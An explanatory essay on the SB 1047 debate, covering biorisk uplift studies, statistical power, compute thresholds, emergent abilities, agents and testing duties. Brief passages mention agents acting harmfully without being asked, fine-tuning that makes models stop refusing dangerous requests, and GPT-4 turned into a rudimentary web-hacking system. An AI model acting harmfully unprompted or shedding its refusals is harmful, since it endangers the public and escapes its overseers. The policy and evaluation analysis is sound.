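To estimate how fast models are approaching a dangerous capability, researchers need to give the same test to several generations of them. The two models RAND tested dated from the same summer, and OpenAI tested only versions of GPT-4. Repeating such experiments for every new model would be expensive. The biosecurity organization SecureBio estimates in its post *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that an uplift study with enough statistical power costs millions of dollars. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions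 or tasks that researchers give directly to a model, costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to rerun.

SecureBio suggests linking uplift studies to benchmarks. Researchers would go through the records of an uplift study, find where the model misled people or failed to help, and write benchmark questions about those failures. If a newer model answers them correctly, it might have given more uplift in the same study. Researchers could then learn something about several later models from one expensive experiment, although nobody can be sure that the link holds. SecureBio also warns that progress may not be smooth. Coding agents, for example, spread very quickly once they became good enough for everyday programming, and there may be no way to know in advance where the equivalent point is in biology.

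### Could any result count against the advocates?

Skeptics reasonably objected that if advocates dismiss a small study because it lacked statistical power, and a large one because the next model may be different, then no study can count against their claim. The advocates would then not be testing it.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of research on language models and specialized biological AI tools, makes a similar complaint. It calls for a clear account of how AI would increase the risk and a robust method for testing that account. It found that much of the existing research was speculative or weak in its methods, and that the available studies suggested no immediate risk from the models of the time. A commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, an online forum post, was more forgiving. The commenter wrote that strong statements had been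 fair before anyone had time to do the studies, but that as AI policy gained traction, people needed to go back and check the assumptions.

The charge of unfalsifiability is fair when advocates claim only that some future model will give dangerous uplift. That claim specifies no model, date or amount of uplift, so no experiment can refute it. It is also a weak argument for passing a law in any particular year.

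But even this vague claim should lose credibility if strong studies keep finding no uplift. Suppose someone gives equal weight to two views of progress, one in which each new generation of models has a 30% chance of being the first to give uplift, and one in which the chance is 5%. Their forecast for the next generation is about 18%. If three generations in a row give no uplift, the 30% view becomes much less believable, and the forecast for the fourth generation drops to about 12%. An advocate who never lowers their forecast in these circumstances is not reasoning from evidence.

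Advocates can also make the claim specific enough to test. They would have to name the model or class of models, the kind of person it is supposed to help, the task, and the smallest gain they would consider dangerous. The threshold for danger is the hardest to specify, and the January studies did not include one.

Once someone has set the smallest gain that matters, researchers can use standard methods to look for evidence that a model is safe. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, explains that an ordinary p-value can count against the hypothesis of no effect but never in its favor. An equivalence test instead checks whether the data rule out every gain large enough to matter. A confidence interval, which gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, can be used for the same check.

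In RAND's study, the 95% confidence interval for the two models together runs from scores about 1.25 points worse than with the internet alone to about 0.8 points better. If RAND had decided beforehand that only a gain of a full point or more was dangerous, this result would have been direct evidence that the two models, taken together and with their safeguards on, did not give a dangerous amount of help with planning. For LLM A alone, the interval runs up to about 2 points better, so the same test would have been inconclusive.

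Later researchers have tried to set such limits in advance. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, define "material" uplift as a gain that is both statistically significant and large enough to be meaningful, and fix the criteria for participants and tasks before the test begins. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates how the risk of an attack would change if AI systems increased the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesize a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan attacks.

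A trial could detect a gain of 10 percentage points, but it would be expensive. If 5% of people could do the work with the internet alone and 15% could do it with a model, a trial with about 140 people in each group would have 80% power to find the difference.

Planning for high power does not guarantee it, however. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people for a laboratory trial they expected to have 90% power. They had assumed that about 19% of the internet-only group and about 40% of the group with models would complete the main tasks. So few people in either group did so that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state clearly what an uplift experiment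 does and does not have the power to show. If RAND and OpenAI had put that information in their headline findings, the findings would have been harder to overstate.

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot study with ten people at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They concluded that people differ too much, and success is too hard to measure, for significance tests to make sense. They would prefer researchers to record in detail where each participant succeeds or gets stuck. Such records are a good way to learn how a model helps people, and probably the best anyone can do with ten participants. But they cannot rule out a modest gain, so relying on them alone would make the skeptics' charge harder to answer.

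Skeptics also have to say what would change their minds. The research group Epoch AI found that existing evaluations did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, largely because the evaluations revealed little. It thought that answering the most skeptical critics would probably require studies of people doing physical laboratory work. SecureBio warns that even a well-run study of this kind may not persuade someone worried about a different sort of attacker, such as a trained biologist instead of a beginner.

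Waiting for real attacks would not settle the question either. Mouton and colleagues counted only 36 terrorist attacks with biological weapons in the past 50 years, with a median death toll of zero, and after any new attack investigators would still have to work out whether AI had made the difference. A trial can give an answer sooner, but only if both sides agree beforehand on who takes part, what they have to do and how large a gain would matter. Someone who thought uplift was 50% likely before a trial with 90% power should be about 95% sure of it if the trial found uplift, and about 10% sure if it found none.

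## Why write rules for models and agents that did not yet exist?

The more likely a stronger model is to succeed where a weaker one failed, the less a null result for the weaker model should reassure anyone about the next one. Safety advocates thought such success was likely enough that the law should make developers check for it. Wiener made this argument in his April 2024 statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and advocates repeated versions of it until Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

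### A threshold above every existing model

In a statement that the Senate Judiciary Committee printed in its analysis, Wiener said that safety tests by developers and outside auditors had found warning signs in existing models of what larger ones might do. He did not claim that the existing models were dangerous. He said it would be "prudent and reasonable" to test models for hazardous capabilities before release once their training went past 10^26 operations.

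He did not describe the warning signs or name the tests. RAND's study would not count as a warning sign, but OpenAI's January experiment might, because experts with an unrestricted GPT-4 did somewhat better than experts without it.

Wiener chose the threshold of 10^26 operations because it was more than developers had used to train any existing model, not because anyone had calculated that danger begins there. He argued that beyond it, nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities without testing. The bill also put duties on the operators of large computing clusters, which it defined as those theoretically able to perform at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would take almost 12 days to reach 10^26 operations.

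In June 2024 Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told TIME that no existing system would fall under the bill. In the final text, the California Legislature found that "future development" in AI might help people create weapons of mass destruction.

This reasoning justifies a law only if larger training runs produce more capable models, dangerous abilities are hard to foresee, and lawmakers would be too slow to act once the danger was clear. If dangerous abilities were easy to foresee, developers could wait until they expected one.

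### Compute as a stand-in for danger

The link between compute and general ability is well established. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Researchers have repeatedly found that loss falls smoothly as developers add computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Wiener said that average performance rose predictably with compute, and that performance on any single task also tended to rise, but less predictably.

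However, a developer with better data or training methods can build a more capable model with the same number of operations. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. The timing does not prove that these methods caused the speed-up, and reinforcement learning also uses compute, but it suggests that a model could match the abilities Wiener was worried about without crossing his compute threshold.

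The spring version of the bill also covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The Senate committee found this unclear because nobody had said who would decide which benchmarks counted. By June the clause had been removed, and the Assembly privacy committee proposed letting a state body revise the compute threshold from 2027. In its analysis, the committee considered that the threshold might prove too high if better data and model designs allowed a 10^25 model to cause a critical harm, or too low if 10^26 models turned out to be harmless. In the second case, testing 10^26 models would make little sense once models a thousand times larger existed.

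The state body could not have changed the bill's other condition, that a covered model cost more than $100 million to train, so the law would have weakened as computing got cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million when the law took effect and the price then halved, a developer could have used almost 2 × 10^26 operations, spent less than $100 million and had no duties under the law. The Assembly committee noticed the problem and said the Legislature might have to fix it later.

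The committee also worried about retraining. Under the bill, someone who retrained a covered model would become responsible for it only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations; otherwise the original developer remained responsible. But leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenAI's own guidance indicated that retraining on roughly 200,000 tokens, one 65-millionth as many, could start to change a model's behavior. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after other people had retrained it up to the bill's threshold. Retraining may not give a model new dangerous skills, but it can make the model stop refusing dangerous requests.

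The industry coalition led by CalChamber objected to the whole approach. It argued that a small model could be far more dangerous than a large one, so by equating size with risk, the bill covered both too much and too little. Newsom (2024) raised the same issue that September in his *SB 1047 Veto Message*.

The bill used a model's size to decide which developers had to test, and the test was supposed to show whether the model was dangerous. A huge, harmless model would have passed, so the strength of the complaint that the bill covered too much depends on how much testing costs.

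The complaint that the bill covered too little is harder to answer, and the reply depends on the kind of small model. Among general-purpose models, the largest and most expensive usually gain a new ability first, and smaller ones catch up later. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, made this point in a March 2024 report that both legislative committees quoted. He expected only a few companies to have the most advanced systems at first, but thought the systems might then spread quickly. A rule for the largest models would therefore give early warning of what smaller ones might do next. That warning would help only if someone could extend the rule in time, which the $100 million condition would have made difficult.

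Testing chatbots gives little warning about specialized models, because a model trained on DNA or protein sequences can be far smaller than a chatbot and still do things no chatbot can. Biden's order set a separate, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. SB 1047 had no such provision, and its cost condition would have excluded almost all of these models anyway. This was a real gap in a bill whose supporters talked so much about biological weapons.

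The CalChamber coalition called the risks from small models "very real", which is an argument for a broader bill. The eight organizations that wrote to Newsom in August called the harms the bill addressed "entirely theoretical". Opponents did not have to agree with one another, but a lawmaker could not consistently rely on both claims.

### Do new abilities appear without warning?

If abilities improve gradually, developers can watch a dangerous one develop in smaller models, so there is less need to legislate in advance. Wiener's statement suggested that this would not work, and some research supported him. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*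 (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of this research, gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters was right 1% of the time, one with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in their 2023 conference paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an *L*-token answer right with probability *p*. The average number of wrong tokens is *L* × (1 − *p*). If errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is *p*^*L*. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that errors are not independent, but used this formula as an approximation.

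| Chance of getting each token right | Average number wrong out of 5 | Chance that all 5 are right | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 95% | 82% |

As a model improves, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the chance of a perfect 20-token answer stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Steady progress will therefore look like a sudden new ability to a researcher who gives credit only for perfect answers instead of counting mistakes.

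To test the idea, they scored arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models both ways. The larger models seemed to learn suddenly under all-or-nothing scoring, but improved smoothly when the team counted wrong tokens. With many more test questions, even the small models, which had scored zero on a shorter test, were right slightly more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, more than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The team also made image-recognition systems seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a rule of this kind.

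In a footnote to their August 2024 letter against the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo cited this work as having "debunked" a report that found emergent capabilities and "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in language models. That overstates the work's findings. The "sparks" phrase comes from the title of a separate Microsoft paper on GPT-4, which Schaeffer and colleagues did not examine. They also wrote that they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some reported ones appeared to be mirages. But Schaeffer had been less cautious in public. In a Stanford HAI news article, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, he is quoted as saying that the mirage exists only because of "the programmers' choice of metric."

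Later research has produced evidence for both sides:

- **Jumps that survive better scoring.** *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes an experiment on three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On two large multiple-choice exams, their performance jumped once loss fell below a certain level. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), which reports the experiment, found the same tipping point with scores that give credit for partial confidence in the right answer.
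- **Jumps that depend on luck.** *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes training many small models that differed only in random details. They split into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not, and the split remained under a continuous score. According to Berti and colleagues, the share of successful models rose smoothly with size. One training run can therefore produce a sudden ability even though the odds of getting it change gradually.
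- **No jumps in a large sample.** Berti and colleagues also report a statistical study of more than 5,700 models on twelve benchmarks. It found no sharp transitions on any of them, although progress was uneven.

Berti and colleagues think that some jumps in ability are real. They also question counting wrong tokens to measure arithmetic. If the correct sum is 9724 and a model answers 2724, it has only one token wrong, but it is off by 7,000. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a text on AI agents, still describes whether new abilities appear suddenly as contested.

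The debate matters less to SB 1047 than either side supposed. Many dangerous tasks are all-or-nothing, because an attack plan with one fatal mistake fails. The last column of the table applies to a task with 20 steps that all have to go right. If a model's reliability on each step improved from 70% to 90%, its chance of success would rise from less than 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8. Gradual improvement in a model's skills can therefore suddenly change what people can do with it. Real attackers can check their work and repeat failed steps, so the jump would usually be less sudden than in the table.

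Schaeffer and colleagues also offer a way to see such a jump coming. A developer who measured reliability on each step across several generations of models could notice that they were getting close to completing the 20-step task before any had done so. The researchers recommend smooth measures for forecasting abilities and warn that all-or-nothing scores need a lot of test data. This weakens Wiener's claim that dangerous abilities are hard to predict, but it strengthens his case for testing. It also suggests that tests should give partial credit, whereas OpenAI's accuracy score in January gave no credit for steps after an early mistake.

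### Are lawmakers too slow to wait?

Scharre argued for acting early because AI advances faster than policymaking. He wrote that waiting for concrete harms would "almost certainly result in regulation being too late."

SB 1047's timetable supports the case for writing rules early. According to Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, he published a detailed outline in September 2023, and the bill followed in February 2024. Even if Newsom had signed it in September 2024, outside audits would have started in 2026 and the state would not have revised the compute threshold until 2027, more than three years after the outline. A legislature that started work only after a dangerous model appeared would probably finish after several more generations of models had come out.

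But fast progress is also a reason not to write details into law. The CalChamber coalition predicted that the bill's thresholds would be obsolete within a year, and the June amendments allowed updates, which partly conceded the point. For the same reason, the bill did not specify particular tests. It required reasonable care and left the methods to developers, who could look to federal guidance and industry practice. This made the bill more durable but harder to obey, because developers could not look up exactly what they had to do.

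California already had a rule of civil law, listed in the Senate analysis, that makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Victims of a disaster could therefore have tried to sue a careless developer without SB 1047. But a lawsuit after the disaster would have done little to prevent it, and the developer might not have had enough money to compensate the victims of a mass-casualty attack.

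The argument for acting early is strongest for open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw them after finding a problem. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography, even though the developer's terms of service prohibited it. He wrote that with much more capable models on the way, "we cannot wait for their open release before acting."

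That example shows that a rule against misuse has little effect once anyone can download a model, so a developer has to look for the danger before release. It does not show that later open models will help with biological attacks, because it concerns a harm people had already seen, and images are much easier to make than weapons.

### From future models to present ones

On August 7, 2024, Bengio and Hinton sent California's leaders a letter supporting the bill, along with Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they warned of severe risks from the next generation of AI. They acknowledged that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but saw a real possibility that some catastrophic ones would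 emerge "within years, rather than decades."

They also wrote that removing the bill's basic measures would be a historic mistake, and that this would become even more evident within a year, when more capable systems came out. More capable systems were very likely to come out, since leading companies were releasing them every year. The rest of the prediction was hard to check, because they did not say which ability the new systems would have, whom it would help or how much help would be enough to prove them right. In August 2025, supporters and opponents could look at the same models and disagree about whether the prediction had come true.

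Bengio, Hinton and Russell knew as much as anyone about how AI systems learn, so they were good judges of whether models would keep improving, but they were not experts on what stops people from making biological weapons. Wiener relied on people who knew more biology for that.

In April Wiener had said that current models did not have hazardous capabilities. But in his August 11 reply to Lofgren, he wrote that, according to recent reporting, national security experts had shown that "today's advanced AI models are rapidly approaching a dangerous level" of ability to build biological weapons. He quoted an expert who had tested one of the models extensively and thought such tools had gone from "absolute crap a year ago to being quite good." He also cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who expected models to be able to create new pathogens soon.

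These statements are consistent with the ones he made in April, because a model can approach a danger without reaching it. But "shown" was too strong a word for opinions in newspaper interviews. An expert's impression that a tool has improved quickly is useful evidence about the direction of change, but it is not a measurement of uplift like those RAND and OpenAI had attempted.

In Encode Justice's reply to the House Democrats later that month, Gandhi went further, arguing that the harms the bill addressed were no longer hypothetical, as the Democrats had called them. Gandhi said that AI systems had already given people practical help with acquiring biological weapons and that researchers had turned GPT-4 into a system with rudimentary web-hacking skills. "And these are just the models currently available," Gandhi added. Much of the reply was about the future. Gandhi argued that society should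 not wait for perfect information before reducing a risk, and that leading researchers saw warning signs in the next generation of models.

Pointing to something that has already happened is the quickest answer to the charge that a risk is hypothetical, which is damaging in a legislative debate. But doing so hurt the advocates' case in two ways that Wiener's original argument had avoided. It returned the debate to the models of the day, for which the best experiments had found little or no uplift. It also made the bill look badly designed, since a law meant to deal with danger from existing models should not have exempted all of them.

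On September 9, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta released a statement urging support for the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* quotes their view that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", including wider access to biological weapons. They also said companies could feasibly test for these abilities. The signers included Hinton, who had worked at Google, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI.

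Some of the signers could have seen models that the public had not, so their "soon" carries more weight than an outsider's. However, they were a tiny share of the people who had worked at those companies, and their statement included no test results. Their claim that testing was feasible was better evidence, because the companies were already doing that work and some of the signers knew it firsthand. It also partly answered Lofgren's objection that the tests were not ready, because a company can run a useful test without a standard for exactly when a model is too dangerous to release.

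### Why agents are different

The bill's critical harms included large-scale crimes by a model acting with little human supervision, as well as harm done by people using one. Developers often turn a chatbot into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The bill classed this as a modification after training and required developers' safety protocols to explain how their tests accounted for such modifications. Developers also had to report any incident in which a covered model acted without a user's request in a way that clearly increased the risk of a critical harm.

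Bengio and colleagues wrote that risks such as attacks on infrastructure and the development of weapons were "compounded" as companies built agents that could take significant actions without human direction. They did not explain how, but there are good reasons to think the January experiments could not settle the question.

Neither experiment tested an agent. In both, a person had to think of the right questions, recognize wrong answers and turn the useful parts into a plan. A poor plan might mean that the model knew too little, or that its user did not know how to get useful answers from it. An agent can do much of the questioning, checking and planning itself, so a limit that came from the users would not apply to it in the same way.

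The way researchers measure the danger also has to change. If a person tells an agent to do something, researchers can still measure uplift the way RAND and OpenAI did. But if an agent does something harmful that nobody asked for, there is no person whose abilities it has increased, so a study of people using a chatbot would not measure the risk. Researchers would need a capability evaluation to find out whether the system can do the harmful thing, and they would also have to find out whether it would do it in realistic conditions.

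Agents can also retry a task at little expense. If an agent has a 5% chance of completing a task, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A study that gave each participant one attempt would make this agent look almost useless.

Making many attempts only helps if someone can tell which one worked. A hacker usually finds out at once, by getting into the system or failing to. In biology, it may take weeks of laboratory work to find out whether a plan is any good, so 50 untested plans may be little better than one. Laboratory work could therefore hold back agents as well as people. An agent that works only through a computer can't grow a cell culture. It could try to hire people or order services, but suppliers can check their customers and refuse suspicious orders. Lofgren and Eshoo's case for controlling the physical tools needed to make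 weapons therefore applies to agents too.

The argument from agents answers the January studies less well than advocates implied. It gives good reason to think that the experiments underestimated how well AI could plan an attack, but much less reason to think that agents would overcome the difficulties of laboratory work. It does support the bill on cyberattacks and autonomous crime, which need no laboratory and which RAND and OpenAI had not studied. Opponents who treated the lack of biological uplift as evidence against the whole bill ignored these harms.

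In 2024 there was little evidence about agents either way. The web-hacking study that Gandhi cited described only rudimentary skills, and companies were still working to make agents reliable. Agents have since become far more capable. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the evaluation group METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, could work for at least 16 hours, close to the longest that METR's existing tasks could measure.

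## Would testing duties have cost little if the danger never came?

Safety advocates and skeptics disagreed about how likely a dangerous model was, and the experiments of 2024 could not settle the question. The advocates also made an argument that they thought skeptics could accept without changing their minds about the risk. They argued that a law could require developers to test their largest models, and to take expensive precautions only if the tests found something dangerous. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary should expect the tests to find nothing dangerous and developers to pay for little except the testing.

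An evaluation-triggered duty, or if-then commitment, applies only if a test shows a dangerous capability. The spring version of SB 1047 came close to this design. The version that reached Newsom in September was further from it, and under it a developer with a harmless model would have paid for much more than tests.

### The "science fiction" reply

Some AI investors had dismissed the bill's scenarios as science fiction. In their August 2024 letter, Bengio and colleagues answered that if the risks were "really science fiction", companies "should have no issue with being held accountable for mitigating them."

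The reply works only if the duty costs very little when there is nothing to find. A developer that doubts the danger would still object to paying for tests, and would object more if a court could later rule that the tests had been careless. Bengio and colleagues partly addressed this by listing what the bill left out. Developers would not need a license or the state's permission to train or release a model, and they would assess the risks themselves. They would also not face strict liability, which makes a company pay for a disaster even if it took every reasonable precaution.

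Holden Karnofsky set out the general form of the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published the paper on September 13, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill. Karnofsky accepted that existing models probably could not help many more people make catastrophic weapons, citing RAND's January finding. His rule was that if a model has capability X, its developer must have protections Y in place, and must delay release or further development until they are.

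In his main example, a model triggers the duty when it can advise an attacker well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He called this triggering capability a tripwire and suggested that "substantial" might mean more than 10%. He imagined an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. Once a model crosses the tripwire, the developer can release it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do these things should not release the model or even keep it.

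Karnofsky thought people who disagreed about the risk could compromise on if-then commitments. Those who expect the capability soon would get important protections soon, while those who expect it late or never would see the commitment "amount to little beyond running evaluations". The idea also appealed to some people who wanted policy to wait for evidence. According to the newsletter Transformer, a paper on evidence-based AI policy proposed deciding in advance which findings should lead to which responses, much like an if-then commitment.

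Karnofsky thought it was probably too early to make companies follow particular commitments. He guessed that policymakers might be able to base regulations on well-tested ones in about two years. In the meantime, he thought governments could give companies reasons to write their own. SB 1047 partly fits this advice, because it left each developer to write its own safety protocol, but it also let the state sue over that protocol.

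He also wrote that it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has a tripwire capability. So no developer could satisfy a law that demanded proof of safety, however harmless its model. The burden on developers depends heavily on how much assurance the law requires.

Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Anthropic already had a policy of this kind, so a legal requirement would have cost it less than it would have cost a competitor with no such policy.

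### The exemption in the spring bill

In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee described a provision called the "positive safety determination". To make one, a developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had or might come close to having a hazardous capability, while leaving a safety margin and allowing for what people might add to the model later. By June, Wiener had renamed this the "limited duty exemption" and changed the standard to "reasonable assurance", which the bill's June 5 text defined as something short of full or practical certainty.

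The exemption worked in four steps:

1. **Before training.** A developer could claim the exemption at once if its model would be no more capable than another exempt model, or than a model below the threshold that plainly had no hazardous capabilities.
2. **During training.** A developer that could not claim it yet could still train the model, but had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that named the tests it would run.
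3. **After training.** The developer ran the tests. If they gave reasonable assurance that the model had no hazardous capability, the developer certified this to a new state office, and the main duties ended.
4. **If the tests found danger.** The developer had to put safeguards in place before release, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

A developer that claimed the exemption in good faith before training but turned out to be wrong was still in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties.

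*Thoughts on SB-1047*, an essay by a supporter of the bill, predicts that most covered models would have been exempt for some time. The first models above the threshold would probably have had no hazardous capabilities, and only a few organizations, perhaps three, would have had to show this from scratch. Everyone else could have pointed to a stronger model that was already exempt. A developer whose tests found no hazardous capabilities could also have published its model's parameters.

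This is close to Karnofsky's rule. A developer with a harmless model would have paid for the tests, some temporary precautions and a certificate. A confident skeptic would mainly have worried that the state might challenge a sound exemption in court. *Thoughts on SB-1047* treats this risk as decisive, and its author would have opposed the bill if such challenges were likely to succeed against developers who had tested properly.

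### Why the exemption disappeared

Opponents attacked the exemption. In a letter published by the R Street Institute, a coalition called it the precautionary principle written into law. That principle requires people to show that something new is safe before they do it. The coalition wrote that developers would have to guarantee, before training began, that nobody could misuse their models.

The word "guarantee" was wrong, since the bill asked for reasonable assurance and a developer could train a model without claiming the exemption. But the coalition was right that the bill put the burden of proof on developers, who had to meet the duties unless they could show that their model was safe enough. Any law that requires testing before release does this to some extent. People who think the state should have to prove the danger first will not accept a testing duty just because it costs little.

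CalChamber's coalition raised a more practical objection. It argued that developers faced a "perpetual catch-22" because they had to train a model to test it, but could not train it until they had determined that it was safe. The Senate committee had already explained in April that this was a misreading. The bill asked developers to determine before training whether they could make a finding of safety, and those that could not were still free to train the model under the precautions.

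The objection succeeded anyway. In June, the Assembly privacy committee quoted it and proposed abolishing the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model would have to set up a safety program and assess the model's risks. The committee thought it was confusing to ask developers to assess a model that did not exist yet. It also wrote that the bill rested on the notion that advanced models are "inherently risky above a certain compute threshold", so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely.

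The confusion over timing was a reason to drop only the exemption before training. Lawmakers could have kept the one after training, when the developer would have had a model to test. The argument about inherent risk weakened the advocates' case more. In April, Wiener had defended the threshold as the point beyond which nobody could rule out danger without testing, which implies that testing might rule it out. If size alone makes a model risky, good test results can't justify exempting it, and skeptics lose their main reason to accept the law.

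The supportive essay's author added a note calling the change unfortunate, because it probably made compliance notably more expensive without improving safety, and became less sure that the bill was good. A developer whose tests found no danger could still argue that its model needed few safeguards, but it would keep paying the other compliance costs.

The phrase "without improving safety" goes too far. Under the old design, a developer could run weak tests, find nothing and become exempt from most of the law. The same essay lists this as a concern. Auditing every developer would have made this harder to do. The Legislature could also have had an outside auditor check each claim of exemption, which would have kept the exemption for developers whose tests were sound and found nothing.

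### What a clean result would still have cost

Under the final text, a developer whose model passed every test would still have needed security against theft and misuse, a way to shut the model down and a process for reporting safety incidents. It would also have owed the following:

- **A safety protocol.** It had to write one, put senior staff in charge of it, review it every year, publish a redacted copy and give the Attorney General the full version on request.
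- **Tests and records.** It had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep the records for as long as the model was in use plus five years.
- **Audits.** It had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report.
- **Signed statements.** Within 30 days of release and every year after that, its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a statement assessing the harms the model might cause and describing the tests behind that view.
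- **Employee reports.** It had to run an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns.
- **Legal exposure.** The Attorney General could sue if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

Two parts of the original idea remained. A developer only had to take reasonable care to add "appropriate" safeguards, so a harmless model needed few, and the ban on release applied only if the model posed an unreasonable risk. Security measures also had to be appropriate to the risks. But the paperwork and audits depended on the model's size and cost, regardless of the test results.

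The sponsors' explanations did not keep up with the changes to the bill. Their page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* says that developers test for risks and "adopt precautions for models assessed to be risky". This describes the spring bill well but the final bill only partly.

Few of these duties look expensive for a company that spends more than $100 million on computing for one model. The Assembly committee called them "not onerous", partly because they broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had promised the White House to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that the company had spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it.

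If companies were already doing the work, the law would have added little to their costs, but it would also have added little testing, so the sponsors needed to point to some other benefit. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, wrote that voluntary promises may shift as companies change leaders and face new competitors. A law would hold careful developers to their promises and cover developers that had made none. This is a reasonable answer, but it means the bill's real burden was the loss of freedom to change course, along with the audits and the risk of lawsuits. California's later law, SB 53, passed in 2025, does not require independent audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

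### Vague standards and lawsuits

On July 1, 2024, Wiener responded to two of the bill's most prominent critics, the startup investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In its August 2 reply, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said little about the cost of testing and worried mostly about what a court or state official might do to a developer afterward.

Some of the firm's objections were mistaken. It argued that the $100 million condition would not protect startups, because several it had funded had raised more than that. But the condition applied to the computing cost of training a single model, and a startup could raise far more than $100 million without spending that much on one training run. The firm also warned that at least three existing models exceeded the bill's lower threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied only to retraining a covered model, and there were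 no covered models to retrain.

The complaint about criminal liability was partly fair. Y Combinator had claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, which Wiener rightly called false, since perjury requires a deliberate lie. Andreessen Horowitz answered that an executive would have to swear to a judgment about how large a future harm might be. Lawyers would tell clients to list every conceivable risk, and the state would learn very little from the statements. Replacing the oath with an ordinary signed statement made prosecution less likely, but developers still had an incentive to list everything.

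The two sides also disagreed about whether the bill created new liability. Wiener pointed out that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary injury law. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between developers and users usually block negligence claims for purely financial losses. That has little bearing on the disasters the bill was about, since most victims of a biological attack would have no contract with the developer and their injuries would be physical.

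But Wiener understated the new legal exposure. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe then followed. The bill at that point also allowed action over an imminent threat and fines for violations that had harmed nobody. Fines, unlike damages, were capped at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the caps were $10 million and $30 million.

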